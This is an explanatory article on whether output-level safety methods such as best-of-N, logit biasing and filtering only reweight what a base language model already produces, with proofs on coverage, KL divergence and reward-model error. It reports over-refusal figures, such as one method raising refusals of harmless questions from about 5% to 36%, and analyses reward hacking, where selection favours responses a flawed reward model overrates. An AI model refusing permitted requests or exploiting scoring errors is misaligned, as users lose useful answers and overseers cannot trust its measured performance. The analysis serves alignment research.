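# Whether output-level safety methods only refine what a base model already does, and what that means for capability

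## What output-level safety methods are and what the claim says

Output-level safety methods make a language model's responses safer without changing the model itself. A program may generate several answers and keep the best one, adjust the probabilities of individual words as the model writes, or check the finished text and replace it if it fails. The main alternative is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Output-level methods appeal to developers who cannot fine-tune, such as those who can only access the model through a company's interface. Researchers also call these methods inference-time, decoding-time or training-free alignment, though those names often cover a somewhat wider group of methods.

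According to a common argument, output-level safety methods can only select or amplify what a model already tends to produce, because they leave its weights unchanged, so they preserve its capabilities but cannot give it a new behaviour. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "can only select" means, and so on how a model produces text.

### From a prompt to a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text it has produced so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

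A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes a fresh set of scores, and the cycle repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

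where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. A language model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

The probability of any one response is usually tiny. A sequence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a joint probability of about one in a million. But a behaviour such as refusing a request can be worded in many ways, and its probability is the sum over all of them. A model might refuse a third of the time even though no single wording has a probability above one in a thousand.

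Operators often adjust the probabilities before sampling. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a constant. A constant near zero makes the program pick the top token every time, and one above one flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero.

### Base models, reward models and distance

A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The base model is the model as it was before someone applied the safety method, and it has often had more training than a pretrained model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows its base model to have been trained further on instructions or human preferences, as most deployed models have. A chat model that already declines most harmful requests gives an output-level method many more safe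 responses to draw on than a pretrained model does.

Fine-tuning works either by imitation, where the model learns to reproduce example responses, or by reinforcement learning, where training raises the probability of responses that score well. Developers usually fine-tune in several stages. The standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) begins with instruction tuning, followed by training a reward model that scores responses in the later stages.

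A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that this number may be a proxy for human preference or, in mathematics and coding, for correctness. The proxy can be wrong. Huang and colleagues distinguish a response's true quality from the reward model's estimate of it, and measure the error as the average squared difference between the two over responses drawn from the base model. This average can be small even when the reward model badly misjudges a few rare responses.

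Two more terms describe how far a method moves the outputs. The support of a model is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. KL divergence measures how far a new distribution $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. A filter that blocks half of a model's responses, by probability, and leaves the others in their old proportions makes each surviving response twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A filter that passes one response in a thousand gives a divergence of about 6.9 nats. If the new distribution gives any probability to a response outside the original support, the divergence is infinite.

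### Three families of method

The simplest output-level methods select among samples, and the standard one is best-of-N. The base model generates N responses, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees the response with the highest score. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and N is 16. Some responses might give only a figure, some might refuse, and one might give the limit along with a warning and the number of a poison line. A good reward model picks that one, but the base model has to generate sixteen responses for a single answer.

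A second family changes token probabilities during generation. Some commercial interfaces let a customer ban certain tokens or add a fixed amount to their logits, which is called logit bias. More elaborate methods use a guidance model, usually a smaller one with safety training, whose token choices steer the base model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) pairs a large model with a small one that has learned to stay safe throughout a response. The two need not come from the same model family but must share a vocabulary, because the method works token by token. Such methods also need the base model's token probabilities, and Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold them.

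Filtering and rewriting act on finished text. A filter might detect that a completed answer explains how to make a weapon and replace it with a fixed refusal. Either a separate classifier or the language model that wrote the answer can make this check. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes rewriting methods such as Aligner, a separate model trained to make an initial answer more helpful and less harmful. Filters and rewriters don't need access to the base model's internals, but they add delay.

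The argument about output-level methods does not cover activation steering, which changes how a model computes its next-token probabilities. As a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to them partway through. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the remaining layers then process the altered state and produce a different next-token distribution, even though the weights stay fixed. An output-level method instead starts from the probabilities the model has already computed. Pan and colleagues count both steering and changes to the prompt as training-free alignment, so not all of their general conclusions apply to output-level methods.

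The boundary of output-level methods is not perfectly sharp. *HeadEdit* (2026) works at the unembedding matrix, the last step inside the model, where activations become logits (the scores for each vocabulary token). It learns from pairs of completions how to correct the logits for each prompt. It improved results in all nine combinations of model and task tested. The paper concludes that a model can represent the information relevant to good behaviour and still fail to turn it into suitable logits. This gives some support to the idea that the wanted behaviour is often already in the model.

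### Where the idea came from

The best-known source of the claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 750 from community forums and existing how-to articles and 250 written mostly by hand. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. The evidence on safety was thinner. Only 13 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to just 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. If fine-tuning mostly selects a style the model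 already has, a program that selects among outputs might do the same job, and Pan and colleagues cite LIMA as part of their reason for studying training-free methods. Later tests have given the hypothesis as a whole less support. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early experiments mainly measured chat style, and *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that superficial changes account for much of alignment, especially in safety, but not all of it.

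### Three readings of the claim

The claim that output-level methods only refine what a base model already does is widespread, in various strengths. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) builds it into the definition, describing such methods as starting from a model that can produce high-reward responses "by chance". The abstract of *Best-of-Better-N* puts it as a limit: if the model gives negligible probability to good responses, no way of selecting will find them. These are not the same statement, and the claim has at least three readings that can come apart:

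(a) A response to which the base model gives zero probability can never appear.

(b) A response that is possible but very rare cannot be found at an affordable cost.

(c) The method adds no information of its own.

Reading (a) is true of best-of-N, because the base model produced every response that best-of-N returns. But it rules out very little. Softmax never outputs an exact zero for a finite logit, so a model gives some positive probability to every finite string of tokens, unless the operator has banned tokens or cut off the tail with something like top-k sampling. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore calls literal support "usually the wrong distinction". Fine-tuning also redistributes probability among strings that were nearly all possible before, so it hardly ever produces "new behaviour" if that means behaviour outside the support. A defender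 of the claim who wants to contrast the two kinds of method has to mean something other than reading (a).

Such a defender usually means (b). If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 95% chance requires 29 draws when $p$ is one in ten, 299 when it is one in a hundred, and about three million when it is one in a million. Only the first is practical for ordinary use. Even with enough draws, the reward model still has to pick out the good response, and the proven limits on best-of-N depend on both conditions.

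The theoretical literature expresses the same idea as coverage, meaning roughly how much probability the base model gives to the responses one wants. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) ties the performance of best-of-N directly to it. Huang and colleagues define a coefficient for a target distribution $\pi^\star$ and a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$C^{\pi^\star}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

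A large coefficient means poor coverage. For example, if the target always gives one particular response, which the base model gives with probability one in a thousand, the coefficient is 1,000.

Experiments that appeal to (b) need care over the number of samples. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) compared a four-billion-parameter model at 8 and at 40 attempts per task, on open-ended work graded against a rubric. The extra attempts raised the average score only slightly, and the scores stayed clustered around 0.65, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored mostly near the top of the range. The paper calls this a capability ceiling. The result is good evidence that five times as many samples made little difference, but it cannot establish much about rarer behaviour, since 40 attempts have only a 4% chance of producing something that happens once in a thousand.

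Reading (b) also fits some families better than others. Sampling can only find a rare response if the model happens to produce it, whereas changing token probabilities can make that response more likely. Adding 10 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so a token that would have appeared once in 20,000 draws now appears about half the time, with almost no extra computation. *DeAL* (2024), which treats generation as a search guided by alignment goals, claims that a method with access to every token's score can, with a wide enough search, force a model to behave in any desired way. The paper makes this claim in a remark about access to the vocabulary, without measuring it, and acknowledges that the search would take time and computation. The remark is still a fair objection to stating (b) as a law about output-level methods in general.

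However, choosing which tokens to boost requires knowledge. If the base model does not supply it, the method must, and this is the subject of (c). Best-of-N adds a little information, because picking one response out of 64 conveys at most six bits. A guidance model can add more, because it contributes its own probabilities at each token. A rewriting model can replace the whole answer with text that does not depend on the base model. So (c) is false as a claim about every output-level method. For a given method, the useful question is how much information it adds and whether that matters for the desired behaviour.

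Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and then by how much shorter that program can be with access to a model's weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that, for many hard tasks, access to a pretrained model makes the program very short. No one can compute the shortest program exactly, so they built programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

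Their programs include fine-tuning on a few compressed examples as well as methods that leave the weights frozen. So output-level methods are not the only ones that add little information, and (c) distinguishes them from fine-tuning no more cleanly than (a) does. The same experiments show that a capability can be present and still require a long program to reach. Getting the best available performance from a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while far shorter programs reached the same level after post-training. None of the three tasks was a safety task, so how far the figures apply to behavior such as refusal is an open question.

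### Capability held and capability delivered

The common argument also claims that if a method leaves the weights unchanged, it leaves the model's capability unchanged. Pan and colleagues list this among the advantages of training-free alignment, on the grounds that avoiding parameter updates better preserves what a model knows. The claim has some support. In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), fine-tuning a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems substantially lowered its accuracy on three general benchmarks. Add-on components that left the original weights frozen carried no such lasting risk, because removing them restored exactly the original model. Switching off any output-level method, such as a filter, also restores the original model.

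But users get the base model with the filter on, so an output-level method can reduce the capability delivered to them even though it cannot damage the capability held in the weights. Pan and colleagues' own measurements show this difference. The seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 refused 5.05% of a set of harmless questions on its own and 36.12% with RA-LLM, a method that runs an alignment check with random portions of the request removed. RA-LLM also raised protection against adversarial attacks from 37.6% to 98%. The weights did not change, but about three in ten of the harmless questions went from answered to refused.

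Pan and colleagues add that SafeDecoding, which they class as a fine-tuning method, did worse still, refusing 54.44% of the harmless questions. That comparison is shaky because *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeDecoding as modifying decoding to amplify safe continuations and weaken harmful ones, and *EnchTable* (2025) also classes it as inference-time alignment. If they are right, the refusal rate is at least partly another side effect of intervening on outputs. *EnchTable* also tested SafeDecoding and a fixed safety reminder on coding tasks, and reports moderate gains in safety with "notable utility loss".

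Delivered capability can also rise while the weights stay the same. When Huang and colleagues applied best-of-N to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose above that of the base model's single answers. It then fell as N grew further, because the larger pool contained more wrong answers that the reward model scored highly.

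## What can be proved about selecting and reweighting a model's outputs

One part of the claim about output-level methods is a theorem with a one-line proof. Suppose a method starts from the base model's distribution $p$ over responses to a prompt, multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by a finite weight $w(y)$ of zero or more, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$q(y)=\frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,p(y')}$$

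If $p(y)$ is zero, then $q(y)$ is zero too, however large the weight. Many methods multiply probabilities by weights in this way. A filter that discards failed responses and draws again gives passing responses a weight of one and failing responses a weight of zero. Adding $b$ to a token's logit multiplies that token's probability by $e^b$ before rescaling. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one token with zero probability makes the whole response impossible. The theorem doesn't cover methods that add probability instead of multiplying it, for example by averaging in a second model's distribution or pasting in a canned refusal.

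The theorem matters little in practice because softmax probabilities are never zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that they solve an optimisation problem that includes a bonus for entropy (spread). The slope of that bonus becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero, so no probability in the solution reaches zero. Sparsemax replaces the entropy bonus with a quadratic term and can give exact zeros.

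With an ordinary softmax, zero probabilities come from truncated sampling. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists three common truncation rules besides top-k. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Min-p keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability, and ε-sampling drops every token below a fixed probability.

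Truncation can remove the behaviour a safety method is meant to find. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 97% of the time and with "I", the start of "I cannot", 1% of the time. With top-p set to 0.95, only "Sure" survives, so no sample will contain a refusal that starts with "I". With the same weights and no truncation, about one sample in a hundred would start that way. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) treats truncation as a rule for choosing the support, and measures how often such rules exclude the token a human writer used. An operator who wants best-of-N to find rare safe responses therefore has a reason to turn truncation off, though the pool will then contain more nonsense.

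### The cap on best-of-N

Best-of-N has a much tighter limit than the support theorem. Let $p$ be the base model's probability of giving a certain response, or of showing a certain behaviour in any wording. Best-of-N can return it only if it turns up in at least one of the $N$ draws, so the chance of seeing it at all is a cap on the chance of returning it:

$$\Pr(\text{best-of-}N\text{ returns it}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np$$

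A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand has at most a 9.5% chance of reaching the user with $N=100$ samples, and at most 63% with $N=1{,}000$. If its probability is one in a million, the chance is at most 0.1% with $N=1{,}000$. These limits apply to any method of choosing among the samples, even a perfect one. A real reward model reaches them only if it ranks the wanted behaviour above everything else in the pool.

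The same formula explains why selection can be very effective at removing a common fault. If a model answers harmfully 30% of the time, all of 16 draws will be harmful only about four times in a billion, so an accurate judge could almost always find a safe answer. Selection becomes difficult only when safe answers are rare.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive the exact distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $N$ draws scores no higher than $y$ only if every draw does, so, provided no two responses tie,

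$$\pi^{(N)}(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

One of their examples has three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. With four draws, the formula changes these to 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4%. The best output becomes 3.4 times as likely, close to the maximum factor of four. In general, no response can become more than $N$ times as likely with $N$ draws, because $F(y)-F^-(y)=p(y)$ and $a^N-b^N \le N(a-b)$ whenever $0 \le b \le a \le 1$.

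An operator can also draw responses until one scores above a threshold, instead of fixing $N$ in advance. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. It can produce any behaviour with positive probability, but if a fraction $w$ of responses passes, it takes $1/w$ draws on average. A one-in-a-million behaviour would take a million full responses per question on average.

The gain in quality also slows down as more responses are drawn. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality follows a bell curve across the base model's responses, the expected quality of a perfect selector's choice from $N$ draws is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average. This bound is about 3.0 for a hundred draws, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million.

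### How far selection moves the distribution

Researchers often describe best-of-N by its KL divergence from the base model, for which many papers used the formula $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. It comes from assuming that each response is so improbable that its rank behaves like a continuous number $u$ between zero and one. The highest of $N$ such ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\,\ln\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

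For $N=1{,}000$, the formula gives 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, not an equality as earlier papers had claimed. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As $N$ grows, best-of-N returns the better one almost every time, so the divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

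The error is small when every response is rare. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is 0.002 nats for $N = 1000$ draws and $\delta = 10^{-9}$. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 draws.

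A small divergence from the base model does not guarantee that a method preserves its capabilities, although Beirami and colleagues, like much of the field, take it to imply that the method largely does. This inference is the closest the theory comes to proving the part of the claim about capability. If a model refuses a harmless question 5% of the time and the reward model scores refusals above answers, best-of-N with 100 draws refuses 99.4% of the time. The divergence is about 3 nats, below the formula's upper bound of 3.6, yet the user has lost nearly every useful answer. Wahi makes a similar point about reward hacking, where a method exploits mistakes in the score, and argues that a small change is enough to concentrate probability on an exploit that the base model already produces fairly often.

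### Why token-level methods escape the cap

The factor of $N$ limits methods that choose among finished responses, but changes to token probabilities multiply along the response. Suppose a particular safe sentence has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given the ones before, so the whole sentence has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. Raising each of those probabilities to 0.75 makes the sentence $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times more likely, so it appears roughly once in 315 responses. Each step is a modest change that triples the token's odds by adding about 1.1 to its logit.

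The two kinds of method also work well together. Best-of-1,000 on the original model would return that sentence at most 0.1% of the time, but after the token-level change, a thousand draws would contain it about 96% of the time.

KL divergence barely reflects the difference. If the method applies the same shift at all twenty positions, whatever tokens came before, the divergence is 2.6 nats, less than half the figure for best-of-1,000. KL divergence is an average over the new distribution, so it can stay low even when one particular response becomes far more likely.

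The support theorem still holds here, since the method only multiplies existing probabilities. Beyond that, however, the base model does not place a fixed limit on performance. *LLMdoctor* (2026) proves that as the strength of guidance from a second model grows without limit, the output converges on that second model's top-ranked tokens, so the second model's abilities set the upper bound on performance.

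### Coverage and the errors of the reward model

So far the judge has been perfect. Huang and colleagues asked what any selection method can achieve with an imperfect one. They measure a method by its regret: how far the expected true quality of its responses falls short of a chosen target distribution. Two quantities determine the limit: the coverage coefficient $C$, which is large when coverage is poor, and the reward model's typical error $\varepsilon$, the square root of its average squared error. For any method that samples from the base model and scores the results, there are cases in which

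$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error is 0.01. The unavoidable regret in such a case is 0.01 with a coverage coefficient of 16 and 0.1 with a coefficient of 1,600, and extra sampling does not reduce it. If the reward model were perfect, the bound would be zero, and poor coverage would increase the computation needed without lowering quality. A rare good response therefore takes many draws to find, and the reward model may score it inaccurately even when its typical error is small.

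For best-of-N specifically, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret with two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The term $C/N$ shrinks with more draws, because the pool is more likely to contain something good. The term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ grows, because the pool is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. Selecting such responses is reward hacking. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless, with a true quality of 0, but the reward model gives it a perfect 1 and scores everything else correctly and below 1. The average squared error is only 0.0001, so the reward model looks excellent. But the worthless response wins whenever it is drawn, so the formula for the chance of finding a rare good response also gives its chance of winning: about 0.1% with ten draws, 63% with 10,000, and almost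 100% with 100,000.

Not every error has this effect. Wahi points out that a reward model that overrates every response equally still ranks them correctly, so it does no harm to best-of-N. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this for questions with right and wrong answers by comparing the upper tails of the two groups' scores. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, best-of-N can fail when the scores of wrong answers vary more, even if right answers score higher on average. For example, suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. About one wrong answer in 740 then scores above 6, but only one right answer in 3.5 million does, so the highest-scoring answer in a very large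 pool is almost certainly wrong. The paper also derives a warning sign of oversampling that needs only the reward scores, though its early-stopping rule relies on the scores separating right answers from wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also show that, even with the ideal $N$, plain best-of-N can have regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where the general limit is of order $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. This happens because raising $N$ finds better candidates, but keeping it low is the only protection against the reward model's mistakes.

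Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims to give each response a weight of

$$w(y)=\max\!\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff. The algorithm first draws a pool of responses and uses their scores to calculate the cutoff that makes the weights average one. It then goes through samples one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. With scores between 0 and 1, no weight can be much above $1/\beta$. In the example of the worthless response, a $\beta$ of 0.01 would hold its probability to about 1% no matter how many samples the algorithm drew. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$ the method matches the general limit up to a constant factor, and that its guarantee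 does not worsen as $N$ grows.

The pessimistic method's measured advantage over best-of-N was smaller than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues ran both methods on a small model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples per question. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well as possible in that case.

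A milder remedy is soft best-of-N, which favours high-scoring outputs without always choosing the highest. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found, in theory and in experiments, that it reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

### The objection from win rates

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier case against best-of-N, which Block co-wrote, depends on what one measures. Developers rarely observe a response's true quality as a number. They train reward models on people's judgments of which of two responses is better, and often evaluate the results the same way. Sriraman and Block therefore replace expected quality with win rate, the chance that a method's response beats a single draw from the base model, with ties counting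 half. They replace the squared error with $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is essentially how often the reward model and the true ranking disagree about a pair of base-model responses. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error but does not affect best-of-N or this pairwise error.

Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The bound still depends on coverage, measured as the share of the target's probability in excess of $M$ times the base model's. If the target always gives a response that the base model gives one time in a thousand, that share is 90% for $M=100$ and zero for $M=1{,}000$, which agrees with the cap derived above.

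The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues show best-of-N failing in cases with a few rare responses of very high quality, which greatly affect an average but barely change a win rate. Win rates are also insensitive to rare, very bad responses, which matters for safety. A slightly clumsy answer and a catastrophic one each count as one loss, so a method can have an excellent win rate and still occasionally produce a catastrophic answer. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in expected quality. When the concern is rare, serious harm, expected quality seems the better measure, provided someone can quantify the harm.

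Reward hacking is still a problem when performance is measured by win rate, because best-of-N with too large an $N$ selects responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A simpler remedy works here, which is to choose a number $M$, draw many samples, and return one at random from the top $1/M$ by score. With $M=100$ and 10,000 samples, the method picks at random from the best hundred. The worthless one-in-10,000 response would then have about a 1% chance of selection, however large the pool became. Sriraman and Block prove that, for win rate, this method is optimal with the right $M$ and the earlier pessimistic algorithm can do arbitrarily worse.

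### When the reward must itself be learned

Both analyses take the reward model as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026) instead ask when a program can learn to select good responses from labelled examples alone. They assume that each response is either good or bad, and that the base model gives a good one with probability at least $\gamma$ on almost every prompt. About $(1/\gamma)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ draws are enough to include at least one good response with probability $1-\epsilon$. If a tenth of the model's responses are good, for example, 46 draws give a 99% chance of including one.

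Hanneke and colleagues prove that the program can learn to pick the good response if and only if a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest set of prompts, each with a pair of responses, for which every possible assignment of "good" and "bad" within the pairs agrees with some reward function the program allows for. If there is no largest set, the dimension is infinite, and knowing which response is good in any number of pairs may not help with the next pair.

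The method learns to compare two responses, then runs a tournament over the pool. If every comparison between a good and a bad response is correct, each good response beats all the bad ones. A bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it always has fewer wins than any good response. The number of labelled pools required for the guarantee grows roughly with the square of the pool size. Poor coverage therefore increases both the labelling required and the computation needed for each answer. If good responses become ten times rarer, the pool must be about ten times larger, and the guarantee requires about a hundred times as many labelled pools.

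Hanneke and colleagues give an example that is a problem for the standard recipe of training a reward model first and selecting with it later. Answers about a dangerous chemical range from vague to detailed, and detail is acceptable up to a limit that varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. The base model is equally likely to give the most detailed acceptable answer or the one just past the limit. A reward model that labels each answer good or bad can do no better than chance on a new prompt, because nothing in its training reveals that prompt's limit. But a selector that sees both answers can always pick the acceptable one by choosing the less detailed, because the limit lies between them. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a reward model with graded scores could avoid the problem, and they give another example in which choosing cautiously also fails.

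### Reinforcement learning has the same support limit

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning might seem free of all this, since it changes the weights. In its usual form it is not. The standard objective rewards high scores but charges for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\beta$ is the price of each nat of divergence. To solve the problem, define a candidate distribution

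$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum using calculus and describes it as an exponential tilt of the base model. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

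The optimal model $\pi^*$ gives each response its base probability times a finite weight, which is exactly the form at the start of this section, so a response that the base model cannot give stays impossible. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the optimal model and the base model have the same support and a bounded ratio between their probabilities, and notes that neither holds without the KL penalty. An output-level method that sampled exactly from $\pi^*$ would therefore behave identically to a perfectly trained model, and the support argument applies equally to both.

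Rejection sampling from the base model can take far more computation per answer than running a trained model, because the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ can be huge. Suppose a response has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0. The optimum gives it a probability of about 2% with $\beta=0.1$ and about 99.8% with $\beta=0.05$. Huang and colleagues point out that matching the optimum by rejection sampling takes on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ draws, where $R$ is the maximum reward. That is about 22,000 draws per answer at $\beta=0.1$ and nearly half a billion at $\beta=0.05$. A trained model needs only one draw because the developer did the extra computation during training.

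Token-level methods can in principle reach the same optimum without rejecting anything. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a formula that multiplies each next-token probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is a forecast of the reward that accounts for every way the response could continue. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the forecast approaches the best reward still reachable through tokens to which the base model gives nonzero probability. Computing $Q$ exactly would require checking every continuation, so real methods use a learned estimate and inherit its errors.

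Practical training departs from this single-step picture. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026), the KL penalty is measured against the version of the model that generated the latest training data, not the original base model. If each round reached its optimum exactly, with the same reward and $\beta$ each time, the weights would multiply, and after $T$ rounds the model's distribution would be proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{Tr(y)/\beta}$. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ would have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.1$. Repetition can move a model very far from the base model, but any output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. Zhang also shows that optimising each token separately generally leads to a different distribution from optimising whole responses, so the formula describes an ideal that some algorithms don't aim for.

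Some training drops the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with $\beta=0$ the objective doesn't refer to the base model, so the trained model can lose knowledge the base model had. The support proof no longer applies, but rare behaviours are still hard to learn in practice. When a model is trained on its own samples, a response that is never sampled gives no reward signal. A one-in-a-million behaviour may therefore need about a million samples before there is one success to reinforce, unless easier successes make it more likely along the way.

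### Why imitation is different

Training on outside examples removes that obstacle, because someone else supplies the response. Training adjusts the weights to minimise $-\ln\pi(y)$ for each example $y$, and the best possible result is a model that reproduces the distribution of the examples. That target does not depend on the base model, which matters only as the starting point. If the model gives an example a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 nats, so the training signal is strongest for responses that sampling would miss. Supplying one such response also conveys about 20 bits of information, while choosing the best of 64 samples conveys at most six.

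Some evidence suggests that the difference shows up in practice. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model by imitation and gave it 256 attempts at each problem in six benchmarks. The number of problems it solved at least once rose or held steady on every benchmark.

The limit depends on whether the examples come from outside the model, not on whether its weights change. Developers also train models to imitate the best of their own samples, and Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example. The target is then the best-of-$N$ distribution, which can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of $N$. If training is perfect and the reward model stays the same, a second round is equivalent to best-of-$N^2$, so three rounds with $N=16$ could raise a probability by a factor of up to 4,096.

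### What the proofs cannot show about real models

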